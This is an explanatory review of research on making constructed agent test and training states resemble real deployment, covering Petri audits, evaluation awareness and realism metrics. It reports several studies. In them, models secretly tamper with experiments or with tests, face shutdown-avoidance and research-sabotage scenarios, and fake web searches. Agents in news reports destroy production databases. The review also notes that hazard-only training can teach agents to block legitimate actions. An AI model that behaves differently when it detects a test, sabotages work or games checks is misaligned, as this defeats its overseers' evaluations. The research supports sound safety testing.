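# Measuring how closely constructed agent states match real deployment

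## Constructed agent states and the deployments they stand for

A constructed agent state is an unfinished piece of an AI agent's work that a developer has written, simulated or edited to put the agent in a chosen situation, usually one where it could do harm. An AI agent here is a language model that can use tools to run commands, edit files, query databases or send messages, often for many steps without human intervention. Developers start the agent from the constructed state and watch what it does next, some to test a model before release and others to train it to behave safely. In both cases, they assume that the agent would act the same way in a comparable situation in deployment, meaning real use. This assumption is more plausible when the constructed state resembles what the agent would encounter in deployment, and researchers have begun to measure that resemblance. Most of the measurements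 come from work on safety tests. There is much less research on training, and findings about tests do not establish what a model learns from training on constructed states.

### How an agent works

A language model only turns text into more text. The software around it, called the scaffold, lets it act. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold combines the user's request with its own standing instructions into one long text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the extended prompt back to the model. This repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model returns a message instead. An episode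 is the complete run, including its instructions, messages, tool calls and tool results. A prefix is the part of an episode up to a chosen point.

Codex sends the full history again at every step and does not rely on the server to remember it. That is convenient for anyone who wants to construct states. An agent's past is a text, and if a developer writes a plausible text with forty tool calls in it, the model continues as though it had made those calls. (One part is hard to write by hand: Codex passes the model's earlier reasoning back in encrypted form.)

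An agent's state at a given step has four parts. The system prompt holds the standing instructions. The tool definitions list what the agent can call and with which arguments. The history contains the messages, calls and results so far. The fourth part, which is outside the text, is the files, databases and services that the tools reach. Real scaffolds also add small items that an outsider might not think of. For example, before the user's first message, Codex inserts a description of the sandbox (the restricted area in which shell commands run), any instructions the user has configured, and a note giving the working directory and the type of shell. Once the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list that stands in for the conversation, so a state late in a long episode may contain only a summary of the early work.

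The text determines what the agent has already seen, and the external systems determine what it will find if it looks again. In a real episode, the two agree because the commands recorded in the text were run on those systems, but in a constructed state, someone has to make them agree.

### A migration with a failed backup

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to move its table of customer orders to a new layout. The plan is to back up the table, drop it, create the new version and reload the rows from the backup. After forty tool calls, the agent has read the migration scripts, fixed two of them, tried the procedure on a small copy and run the backup. The backup script reported success, but the disk was full, and the backup file is a few kilobytes instead of many gigabytes. The next step is to drop the production table.

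A hazard is a feature of the state that makes a harmful action possible or tempting. Here, it is that silent failure together with the permission to drop the table. The agent can drop the table and destroy the only complete copy of the orders, or it can list the backup folder, notice the file size and stop. To find out which it will do, or to train it to check first, a developer needs to place the agent at this point in the work.

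Accidents of this type do happen. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reported that an agent in the coding tool Cursor erased a company's database in nine seconds. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reported that another agent, running on Claude Opus 5, destroyed a database after confusing the production environment with a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* concerns an agent with access to a production server and a finished season of television. These press reports of single cases make the migration example believable, but they don't show how often such a situation arises.

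### Why developers build states instead of waiting for them

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the best public figure on how often agents take irreversible actions. A Claude model classified 0.8% of a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public interface, or about 8,000 calls, as apparently irreversible. That category includes actions like emailing a customer, so the share that could wreck a company is presumably far smaller. Anthropic also believes that many of the apparent data thefts in the sample were other people's safety tests rather than real thefts.

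Drawing more real episodes helps only to a limited extent, because some failures are too rare to sample reliably. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A sample of one million conversations has roughly a one in ten chance of including such a failure. A developer who wants to train on failed backups needs hundreds of varied examples.

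Testing an agent on live systems can cause the harm the test was supposed to predict. If an untested agent meets the failed backup on the company's real server, it may drop the real table. Williams and colleagues describe this as one side of a dilemma. The other is that reconstructing the external systems exactly can be infeasible in practice, since a busy production database depends on other services, on credentials, and on what its users did that morning. So developers work with imitations, which differ in how much of them is real.

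### Three ways to build a state

At one extreme, a model simulates everything. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) built a fictional research project this way in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. Their system prompt told Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that it had worked on the project for two months. The agent then used its tools to read workplace chat messages in which it had objected to an experiment, been overruled and lost some of its posting rights. It pieced together its own past from these invented messages. Full simulation lets a developer stage any hazard, including ones that nobody has yet met. However, every file listing, timestamp and row count in the migration would also have to be invented and made consistent with the others. Lynch and colleagues caution that simulated deployments are never perfect replicas.

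A developer can also start from a recorded episode and edit it. For the migration, they might take a real episode in which the backup worked and change the size of the backup file. *StateGuard* (2026) uses a careful version of this method for training rather than testing. It replays a successful episode exactly up to a chosen step, replaces one action with a prepared faulty one, and lets the agents run live from there. Some of the resulting episodes require the supervising agent to spot the fault unaided, while others demonstrate the repair. *AURA-Eval* (2026) instead keeps the agent's thoughts and actions word for word and has a model rewrite the surrounding context, as little as possible, until the same actions turn from safe to unsafe. Most of an edited episode is as real as its source, but the edited part may be inconsistent with the rest. If the backup file shrinks, the time the backup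 took, the free space on the disk and any later listing of the folder should also change, and a small edit will miss some of these.

In replay, the developer cuts a real episode short, leaves the recorded history unchanged and has the model under study continue it, with or without a new message added at the end. Williams and colleagues take conversations from an earlier model's deployment, keep everything up to a user's message and have the unreleased model write the next response. OpenAI has started to use the method before releases, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The audits in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) also continue real agent sessions.

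Replay comes closest to deployment, but it has limits. Either the recording must already contain the hazard or the added message must introduce it, and recordings of silently failed backups are scarce for the reasons given above. The history also comes from a different model, whose habits may differ from those of the new agent. And when the new agent issues a command that the original agent did not, there is no recorded result to return. Williams and colleagues handle this with a second model that imitates the tools. They give it the original episode, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. A replayed state therefore becomes partly simulated within a few steps, and increasingly so as the new agent's actions diverge from the original agent's.

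### Petri

Much of the research on realism measures states that come from a single tool, Petri (the Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions), which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025. A user of Petri writes a seed instruction, a short description in ordinary language of what to test. For the migration, the user could write "Find out whether a coding agent checks its backup before dropping a production table." A model called the auditor turns this into a scenario by writing the system prompt, defining the tools and sending messages in the role of the user. The model under test, called the target, responds. When the target calls a tool, no command runs. The auditor makes up the output that the command might have produced and sends it back. If the conversation is unproductive, the auditor can roll it back to an earlier point and try something else. A third model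 then reads the episode and scores the target's behaviour.

The documentation for the current version of Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists more than 170 ready-made seeds, 38 scoring dimensions and a default limit of 30 conversation turns. If every tool call takes up a turn, that limit is too low for the migration. A user would have to raise it or supply the agent's first forty calls as a ready-made history, much as Lynch and colleagues did with their chat messages. An older option, which lets the auditor write the opening of the target's replies, is now off by default because many leading models no longer allow this.

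Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute relies on it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed its development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds evaluation tools.

In a standard audit, the auditor must invent system prompts, tool definitions and whole codebases from nothing. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, point out that these inventions often contain details that reveal they are constructed. They gave the auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy or adapt. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, had the auditor draft several versions of each move and revise them using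 feedback from a second copy of the target model.

Meridian Labs' *Dish* documents an add-on that runs the target inside a real scaffold, such as Claude Code or Codex, with that product's own system prompt and tools. The user can also load a real code repository, so the agent sees real contents when it opens a file. But scaffolds automatically give the model details such as its working directory, and the test machine's true directory may contradict the scenario. Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri* explains that the software intercepts these details and lets the auditor rewrite them before the target sees them.

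### Evaluation awareness

The worry behind this effort is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) gives the main reason for concern, which is that a model that recognises a test may act more cautiously than it would in deployment, so the test overstates how safe it is. In the migration, an agent might check the backup because the set-up looks like a test of whether it checks backups. The developer would then record a pass but learn little about how the agent behaves in deployment.

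The error may not always make the model look better behaved than it is. When Lynch and colleagues ran their research-project scenario twenty times on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model expressed suspicion that it was being tested in twelve runs. It secretly tampered with the experiment in seven of those twelve and in four of the other eight. These numbers are too small to show an effect in either direction, but they are a reason not to assume that a model always behaves better when it suspects a test.

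In training, unrealistic states can teach the agent the wrong rule. Suppose a developer rewards the agent for checking the backup, and all the training states have the same slightly too tidy logs. The agent could learn to check backups before dropping production tables, or to check them when the logs look that tidy. Both rules fit the training data equally well, but only the first would help the company with the full disk.

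A developer cannot remove every cue that makes a state recognisable as constructed. Anthropic separates cues in the environment, such as tool results that contradict each other, from cues in the task itself, such as unusual authority or access to sensitive information. A developer can fix the contradictions. But a production table about to be deleted with no working backup is unusual even in real deployment, and removing what makes it unusual would also remove the hazard.

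### The constructed distribution and the deployment distribution

P denotes the distribution of states that a construction method produces, so P(s) is the probability that the method yields state s. Q denotes the deployment distribution, which gives the frequency with which the agent meets each state in real use. A developer can sample from P at will, but nobody has Q itself, so a sample of recorded episodes, called the reference set, stands in for it.

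Developers make P differ from Q on purpose. Let H be the set of states that contain the hazard. If a developer builds only migrations with failed backups, P(H) = 1, while Q(H) is a tiny fraction of a per cent. P would therefore be very unlike Q even if every constructed state were a flawless copy of a real one. It is more useful to compare P(s | H) with Q(s | H), the distributions of states in which the backup has failed, to see whether the logs, file sizes and user's messages look as they would in a real company after that failure. This comparison requires real episodes from H, but developers construct states because such episodes are scarce.

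## Four meanings of realism

Researchers call constructed states "realistic" in at least four senses, and a set of states can be realistic in one sense but not another. The first is that a similar set-up could arise in a real deployment, and the second is that the model acts in the audit as it would outside it. Anthropic distinguishes these two when it discusses how much an alarming audit should worry anyone. The third is that an observer can't tell the states from real ones, and the fourth is that the states' features occur as often as they do in deployment.

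### Definitions

**Plausibility.** A state is plausible if it could occur in deployment. In practice, state s counts as plausible if Q gives a non-negligible probability to states that share its relevant features, such as a large migration, a full disk and a backup script that reports success anyway. This test is more workable than requiring only that Q(s) be above zero, because the exact text of a forty-call history almost never occurs twice, even among real episodes. The features must also fit together. If the disk is full in one tool result and nearly empty in the next, and nobody has deleted anything, the state is implausible even if each result looks ordinary on its own.

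**Indistinguishability.** Constructed states are indistinguishable to an observer if the observer answers "real" equally often for states from P and states from Q. This depends on the observer and on the view, which is the part of the state the observer sees. Many researchers test it by showing a judge one constructed and one real episode and asking which is real. The realism win rate is the share of pairs where the judge picks the constructed episode, so it is 50% if the judge cannot tell them apart.

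**Distributional match.** P and Q match on a feature if each value of that feature has the same probability under both. The total variation distance measures how far they are from matching. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Suppose 50% of real agents' tool calls read files, 30% run commands and 20% make edits, while the shares in the constructed histories are 40%, 40% and 20%. The distance is then half of 0.1 + 0.1 + 0, or 0.1. P and Q can match on this feature and still differ on another, such as the order of the calls.

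A constructed state has **behavioural equivalence** with the matching real state for a given behaviour, such as dropping a database table without checking the backup, if the target model is equally likely to do it in both. Developers can rarely find the matching real state, so they usually compare average rates, for example by forecasting behaviour before release and checking the forecast afterwards. This is a weaker test, because a model that is more careful in half the constructed states than in the matching real ones, and more reckless in the other half, can still have the right average.

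If P and Q were identical, every constructed state would be as plausible as a real one, no observer could tell constructed states from real ones better than by guessing, every feature would match, and the average behaviour would be the same. No construction method makes P and Q identical, and when they differ, a method can do well on some of these four properties and poorly on others.

### Variants of the migration

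Suppose a developer builds 500 migrations in which the backup failed because the disk was full. Each state is plausible, but in deployment backups also fail because passwords expire, connections drop or scripts write to the wrong folder. An agent trained on this set could learn to check the free disk space and never open the backup file.

Wang, Maddi and colleagues (2026) deliberately created this sort of imbalance in *SynAE*, which presents a set of measurements for comparing synthetic agent data with real data. They treated a benchmark of 225 conversations about tourist attractions as the real data, then built synthetic sets in which one repeated conversation made up between 10% and 90% of the items. As the repetition increased, fewer of the real final answers had a synthetic answer near them. Checking the synthetic items one at a time would have missed this problem, because nearly all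 of them stayed close to some real item.

In another variant, the developer assembles histories from the tool calls of many real migrations at different companies. Each tool appears exactly as often as in the reference set, and every result is output from a real system, but the combined state could not occur. For example, the log lists a table at 40 gigabytes, the next query counts only 300 rows in it, and the script the agent just edited is missing from the folder.

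In a milder example, Wang and colleagues swapped keywords in their users' requests, so that someone who had asked for art attractions now asked for sporting ones, while the reply further down could still offer museums or concerts. Their combined score for similarity to the real data stayed high, at 0.95, but validity, the share of items whose tool calls and answers carry out the request, fell from 1.0 to 0.82. Validity is only a rough measure of plausibility, because real agents also call the wrong tools, and a faithful copy of deployment would include those mistakes.

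A third developer writes logs that are slightly too tidy. A judge picks out these states easily, but the agent checks the backup exactly as often as it would in a real company. The nearest evidence for this case comes from Kissane and colleagues, who gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 debugging tasks with a test that no code could pass and told it not to change the tests. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tools and codebases raised the average realism win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%, but did not significantly change how often the model tampered with the tests.

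That result is weaker than it looks because both sets of states were constructed, leaving no deployment rate to compare with, and even the better set was well short of 50%. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether it is in a test. An older model, Sonnet 3.7, tampered slightly more often in the more realistic audits, but the error bars were wide.

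The reverse can probably happen too, because a tool that works slightly differently could easily change what a model does without making it suspicious. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations with GPT-5.2, three measures of evaluation awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their production values. But when they applied the same method to GPT-5.4, it greatly underestimated how often the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the replay environment and production. The awareness and browser findings concern different models, so they do not prove the point.

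### The observer and the view

A claim that a constructed state is indistinguishable from a real one is incomplete unless it specifies the observer. An engineer at the company would immediately reject the constructed migration if the server names were wrong, but an outsider would not notice. A trained classifier might detect a regularity in the timestamps that no person would see.

Model judges also differ greatly from one another. Kissane and colleagues ran one audit scenario on two targets, Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2, and had each model judge both sets of transcripts. The win rate depended heavily on the judge and hardly at all on the target. Ahlqvist and colleagues had each target judge its own audits. Ordinary Petri audits won 14% of comparisons with Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge, 10% with Sonnet 4.6, 2% with Opus 4.8 and 1% with GPT-5.5. In a separate run with a different auditor, the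 small model Haiku 4.5 mistook the audit for the real transcript 66% of the time, so a developer who used only Haiku as the judge would conclude that the problem was solved.

The form of the question also affects the measured win rate. In *measuring eval awareness the realism win rate is fragile*, Menon had Sonnet 4.5 score transcripts one at a time, and no constructed transcript scored higher than any real one, which implies a win rate of 0%. When the same judge saw the transcripts in pairs, the constructed ones won between 28% and 45% of the time.

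The target model is the observer that matters most for predicting behaviour, and nobody asks it during a real migration whether the situation is a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures what models can recognise when asked. It shows each model a transcript and asks whether the transcript comes from an evaluation or from deployment. It collects the evaluation transcripts afresh from the model under study, so that they contain that model's own behaviour. Ahlqvist and colleagues regard this kind of prompted recognition as close to an upper bound on evaluation awareness, and a model's unprompted remarks about being tested as a lower bound. The gap between the two can be large.

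Realism also depends on how much the observer sees. A judge can tell almost nothing from a single line reporting that a backup has finished, but has many chances to find a contradiction among forty tool calls. In *tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little*, Anthropic fellows gave Petri's auditor a tool that writes user messages in the style of WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The win rate rose from 23% to 47%, close to parity, when the judge saw only the first user message, but did not improve when it saw the whole audit. The judge complained less often about unnatural users, but still cited the harmful subject and how neatly the story unfolded.

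The best possible observer never does worse with a larger view, because it can ignore the extra material, but real judges can get confused by a long transcript. The agent also has an advantage over any reader because it can act. It can list a folder shown in the history again, open the backup file and compare the two. The agent's next command may therefore reveal that a prefix was constructed, even if no reader could tell.

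### Recognition from the task and from the environment

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes task-driven awareness, which is suspicion from the task itself, from environment-driven awareness, which is suspicion from faulty surroundings. In the migration, the missing backup is a task cue, and a user who types like a language model is an environment cue.

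To separate the two, Souly and colleagues collected records of their coworkers' sessions with Claude Code, had a model summarise the tasks, and reran them in a simulated version of that scaffold. Any remaining difference had to come from the environment. Most of the models tested did worse than chance at telling the simulated sessions from the originals, and the best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, reached 62% accuracy. Every model could still recognise the simulation when the same scaffold was used with tasks that offered a chance to sabotage safety research. The models often explained their verdicts by citing how sensitive and high-stakes the work was.

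Newer models are harder to fool, even on ordinary tasks. Ahlqvist and colleagues started audits from the first user messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions and compared each audit with the original session. No single technique reached a win rate of 20% with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8 as the judge. Souly and colleagues showed that a developer can nearly close the environment gap for a given generation of models, but these later results suggest that it reopens with the next.

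Adding real deployment materials does little to make a state realistic if the task itself is unrealistic. Kissane and colleagues tested a scenario in which the agent learns that it is about to be shut down and can prevent it. With real system prompts, tools and code, the win rate was still near 0%. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real materials to the rewritten version raised it to 19.3%. When they compared real transcripts with each other, their judge tended to classify the harmful ones as tests, so a realism judge partly measures how unusual a situation is.

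Souly and colleagues argue that task-driven suspicion is tolerable if the tasks have the same distribution in evaluation and deployment, because the model would then be about as suspicious in deployment. A model that suspects a test whenever a production table is in danger would also suspect one in a real company, so its behaviour in the test would still be a fair guide to its behaviour there. The argument is weak where it assumes matching distributions, because developers stage dangerous tasks far more often than such tasks occur in deployment, and a model could learn from this that danger usually means a test.

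### Realism given the hazard

Matching the overall frequencies of deployment would defeat the purpose of a hazardous training set. If one real migration in 10,000 has a silently failed backup, a set that matched Q would need five million migrations to contain 500 failures.

For a state s that contains the hazard, the mismatch between P and Q splits into two parts:

P(s) / Q(s) = [P(H) / Q(H)] × [P(s | H) / Q(s | H)]

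The ratio P(H) / Q(H) is how many times more common the hazard is among constructed states than in deployment, and the developer chooses this ratio. The ratio P(s | H) / Q(s | H) compares the probability of state s among constructed states that contain the hazard with its probability among deployment states that contain it. Conditional realism means that this second ratio is close to 1 across the states in H.

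A test can be recognisable even if its conditional realism is perfect. Suppose that 1% of everything a model meets is a test, that half of all tests contain a failed backup, and that one real episode in 10,000 does. P(H) / Q(H) is then 5,000. The odds of a test start at 1 to 99, and seeing a failed backup raises them to about 50 to 1, or a probability of 98%. An observer who knew these frequencies would be nearly sure it was a test without finding any flaw in it. Adding ordinary migrations to the tests would make a failed backup a weaker sign of a test, but making the logs more realistic would not.

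Training sets also need ordinary cases because an agent trained without them may learn to block legitimate actions. In *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) collected advice from 25 specialists on training agents to defend computer networks. They warn that an agent trained without simulated harmless users may learn to stop attacks in ways that severely disrupt normal traffic. This is expert judgement about agents that learn by trial and error in a simulator, not an experiment on language models, but the reasoning carries over. An agent that has only seen failed backups may refuse to drop any table.

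To forecast rare failures, a developer can oversample them and then correct for the bias, as Williams and colleagues propose. If an agent drops the table in 4% of constructed failed-backup states, and one migration in 10,000 has a failed backup, the forecast is four such accidents per million migrations. This forecast assumes that the agent would also drop the table in 4% of real failed-backup states, so it requires behavioural equivalence within H.

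*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* comes close to a conditional comparison. Its auditor continues real coding sessions and tries to introduce a temptation, such as a colleague's login details in a nearby file. The judge compares the results with 30 other real sessions, ten of which contain misbehaviour by the agent so that misbehaviour alone does not reveal an audit. The continued sessions had a win rate of 0.42, against 0.43 for the untouched sessions they came from and 0.29 for audits that the auditor invented from scratch. However, the main comparison uses only ten source sessions, and it matches on misbehaviour rather than on the temptation, so the ten misbehaving sessions might not contain any exposed login details.

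The same audits show how a state can become more realistic by losing its hazard. In several runs, the agent never came across the colleague's login details, because the auditor did not press the agent. Ahlqvist and colleagues had a similar problem when they revised each of the auditor's moves to look more like deployment. With GPT-5.5 as the target, the score for keeping to the intended scenario fell from 0.88 to 0.73. A conditional comparison must therefore first check that the constructed states still contain the hazard.

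It also depends on how broadly the developer defines H. If H covers every risky database operation, real examples are easier to find, but the comparison mixes failed backups with routine deletions, and a judge can tell the constructed examples from the real ones by the task alone. If H covers only silent backup failures on a full disk just before a table is dropped, the comparison is exact, but there may be no real episodes to use.

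## Choosing the real episodes to compare with

A realism score compares constructed episodes with a particular set of real ones, so changing the real episodes can change the score even if the constructed ones stay the same. Kissane and colleagues say their win rate depends heavily on the deployment data, and they used two sets. One held 25 of the first author's own Claude Code sessions. The other mixed ten Claude Code sessions with twenty WildChat conversations, half of them harmful requests and half from users in unusual or vulnerable situations. The 32.8% win rate for their debugging audits comes from the first set and the rate near 0% for their shutdown scenario comes from the second, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The mixed set was probably easier to beat, because their judge often mistakes real harmful chats for tests, which makes the shutdown result look even worse.

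The score that counts as parity also depends on the reference set. If two random samples come from the same pool of real sessions, each should win half of the comparisons between them. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, untouched real sessions won only 43% of their comparisons with the reference sessions. Both groups came from one public collection, but the selection rules differed. For the untouched sessions, the researchers excluded those with known misbehaviour, took at most four from any code repository and required at least six turns. They compared only ten of these sessions, so chance could also explain the shortfall. They rightly compared their audits' score with 43% rather than 50%, and any developer can get a similar baseline by running the judge on pairs of real sessions.

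### Public collections of agent sessions

A company with a popular agent can sample its own traffic, but outside researchers mostly depend on sessions that developers have agreed to share. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) gathered almost 18,000 such sessions from 707 public code repositories, with about 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. The developers had installed a tool from the company Entire that records each session and stores the log next to the code. The logs contain the prompts, the agent's replies, and its tool calls and their results. In about 6,600 sessions, they also include the model's reasoning.

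Everyone in SWE-chat opted in and works on public code. Baumann and colleagues warn that this selects early adopters and leaves out private company code, so the dataset is missing users such as a firm migrating its table of customer orders. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. A provider that samples its own traffic but excludes users who opt out has a similar problem, since those users are probably more likely than others to handle confidential data.

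Failures are missing too, because the log never reaches the repository if a developer abandons the agent's work. The sessions in SWE-chat have an average success rating of 73.2 out of 100, but Baumann and colleagues calculate that if abandoned sessions made up 20% of the total and each scored zero, the true average would be 58.6. This gap matters for research on hazards because developers seem unlikely to publish a session in which the agent wrecked something.

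Other collections have different gaps. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines an early release of SWE-chat with 14,789 sessions from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories from coding agents. More than 9,000 of the SpecStory sessions lack the agent's name, and all of them lack the model's. *AgentLogs* (2026) covers agents that run on GitHub's own servers and includes sessions that failed. But nearly all its sessions involve a single agent, GitHub's Copilot, a quarter lack the model's name, and the text that started the agent's work is often missing. *SWE-Together* (2026) draws on several donated collections besides SWE-chat, including DataClaw and a set of traces from the Hyperswitch project. *Trace2Eval* (2026) uses traffic from consenting customers of an online coding service, but the full traffic is not public, so others can't use it as a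 reference set.

Researchers then filter these collections further. *RealSWE* (2026) starts from 5,851 SWE-chat sessions, keeps only the first request in each and ends up with 718 prompts. The continuation audits started from the same number of sessions and kept 716, all in English and from Claude Code, in which the agent wrote all the code. About 31 of a random hundred of those would have come from Entire's repository, so the researchers capped each repository at four. A comparison with SWE-chat can therefore cover quite a narrow group of users.

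### Old data, missing images and privacy edits

WildChat appeared in 2024 and contains chats, not agent sessions. Ahlqvist and colleagues used twenty of its conversations as the reference for most of their audits, the same twenty that Kissane and colleagues had used. A judge who sees a 2026 agent next to an old ChatGPT conversation can tell them apart by the subject, the user's habits or the style of the replies, none of which shows that the agent's episode is a test. Forecasts of deployed behaviour are also measurably less accurate when they use WildChat in place of recent traffic.

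Coding sessions also become outdated quickly. Between the April and September 2026 releases of SWE-chat, Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 68.8%, and the share of agent-written code that developers kept rose from 44.3% to 59.4%. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all the committed code rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. Some of this reflects new contributors rather than new habits, because the number of repositories more than tripled between the releases. Tang and colleagues found that from February 2025 to April 2026, breakdowns between developers and agents became rarer per user message, but violations of explicit instructions made up a growing share of them.

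A developer who refreshes the reference set to keep up with such changes can no longer compare new win rates with earlier ones. To restore the comparison, the developer can keep some of the old constructed episodes and score them again against the new set.

Published logs also lack things that the original agent saw. SWE-chat omits images that users attached, and in one of its sessions a user reports a broken feature with a screenshot. If a developer builds a state from a log like that, the target sees a user refer to a picture that isn't there. The target may reasonably find this odd, even though every word of the log is real.

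Privacy edits create subtler differences between real and constructed episodes. Before releasing SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues used software to remove names, email addresses and phone numbers from the text, then a scanner to remove credentials such as API keys and database addresses. Constructed episodes usually contain all of these, so a judge could identify the real ones by looking for the gaps. The edits sometimes remove the hazard itself. One scenario in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* tempts the agent with a colleague's login details, but the reference sessions come from a collection whose makers had removed such details.

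Running the same redaction software over the constructed episodes makes the comparison fair, but the target still sees the gaps if the developer built the state from a redacted log. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026), which turns SWE-chat sessions into coding tasks, replaces personal identifiers with pseudonyms, but invented values can also look fake. In one continuation audit, the model Kimi K3 wrote that a made-up identifier for the model-sharing site Hugging Face looked like a "fake mocked value".

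### The UK AI Security Institute's matched control

Several of the main realism studies use sessions from people who research AI safety. Kissane and colleagues used the first author's sessions, Ahlqvist and colleagues used those of fellows at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, and Souly and colleagues used their coworkers' at the UK's AI Security Institute. Colleagues' sessions are recent, complete and easy to get permission for. But a few researchers' work is a small and unusual part of deployment, and the permission may not cover publication. The fellows donated their sessions for internal use only, so outsiders cannot repeat that comparison.

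Comparing safety tests with a team's everyday work also mixes task cues with environment cues. Souly and colleagues separated the two by adding reruns of ordinary work between the real sessions and the tests:

| Dataset | Tasks | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Real sessions | Everyday work of institute staff | Claude Code |
| Reruns | The same work, as summarised by a model | Simulated scaffold |
| Sabotage tests | Scenarios written by the researchers | Simulated scaffold |

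The researchers logged the requests that their coworkers' copies of Claude Code sent to Anthropic and rebuilt the real sessions from them. They also used these requests to learn how Claude Code defines its tools and manages its context, and they built a scaffold on top of Petri that imitates this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user and made up the tool results. In the sabotage tests, the target works as a research assistant inside an AI company. Its job might be to generate training data that makes a model less inclined to preserve itself, and in many scenarios that model is the target itself. Each scenario gives the target chances to do the work badly on purpose.

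The reruns use the same tasks as the real sessions, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the environment. The reruns also use the same environment as the sabotage tests, so if models recognise the sabotage tests but not the reruns, the tasks must be responsible.

Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5 served as judges. GPT-5 took the sabotage tests but did no judging. Each judge saw pairs of transcripts in random order and picked the one more likely to come from an evaluation. All three picked out the sabotage tests, but on the reruns only the Opus 4.5 preview did better than chance, with 62% accuracy.

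A second method gave the same pattern. The researchers loaded one transcript at a time into the model's context, as if it were the model's own conversation, and asked the model whether the conversation had been an evaluation. The models answered yes about equally often for real sessions and reruns, and much more often for sabotage tests. The new scaffold did make the sabotage tests seem less like tests, though. When Sonnet 4.5 compared the scaffold's version with the standard Petri version, it picked the standard one as more test-like 74% of the time.

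A judge whose accuracy is reliably below chance is detecting a difference between the real and constructed episodes but misinterpreting it. If it is right only 40% of the time, reversing its answers would make it right 60% of the time. The institute's work may be the cause. Its staff build evaluations, so their real sessions probably mention tests a lot. One staff member used Claude Code on a project that edited transcripts so that models would report being in deployment. A judge looking for signs of an evaluation could easily mistake a session like that for one.

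Two features of the design also make the comparison harder to interpret. All the real sessions came from Sonnet 4.5, while the reruns contained the behaviour of whichever model was judging. When either of the two Opus models judged, the transcripts in a pair therefore came from different models, and the judge may have reacted to the difference in writing. The reruns also started from a model's summary, so they could have lost odd or specific details of the user's own request.

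The later reruns by Ahlqvist and colleagues are a tighter control because they keep the user's own first message and are compared with the original session for the same task. Their win rate stayed below 20% with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Revising the auditor's moves helped with all four targets and running the target in a real scaffold helped with three, but doing both was no better than doing one. The drop from near-parity may be because newer models are better judges, but the tighter pairing and the different sessions could also account for part of it.

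### When deployment has no examples of the hazard

If one migration in 10,000 has a silently failed backup, a reference set of 25 migrations has about a 0.25% chance of containing one. Even a much larger set can miss rare failures. Suppose a developer searched a random sample of 18,000 migrations and found no failed backups. By a standard rule of thumb, the upper 95% limit on the true rate is 3 divided by 18,000, or one in 6,000. At a company whose agents run a million migrations a year, backups could still fail many times a year, and the developer would have no real example to compare with.

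One option is to cut every episode just before the hazard appears. For the migration, the judge would see real and constructed episodes only up to the moment when the backup script starts. This makes real examples much easier to find, but the comparison then tests only the instructions, the tool definitions and the early history, not the false success message or the tiny backup file. It can also penalise a good construction. A real migration that is about to run out of disk space may show warning signs earlier, and a judge who has only ordinary migrations for comparison could mistake a realistic warning sign for a flaw.

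When the prefix is a real recording, only the developer's additions need testing, but a judge who sees the whole episode may give them little weight. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* reports that 92% of the variation in the audits' win rates lay between source sessions and only 0.1% between the three scenarios, and concludes that a continuation inherits its realism from its prefix. Another possible explanation is that the judge reacted mostly to the long real opening rather than to the auditor's additions, which ran to three exchanges at most. A harder test would show the judge only the added part, next to what really happened at that point in the original session.

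Another option is to send harmless tasks through the same constructor, as the institute did with its reruns. Kissane and colleagues did this on a small scale with three ordinary programming tasks, and real prompts, tools and codebases raised the win rate on all of them. For the migration, the harmless version would have a working backup. If its logs look fake, the logs in the hazardous version probably do too. A good score is weaker evidence than a bad one, because it doesn't cover the hazard or the shift from safe to dangerous tasks, and the constructor may work differently when it has to create a hazard.

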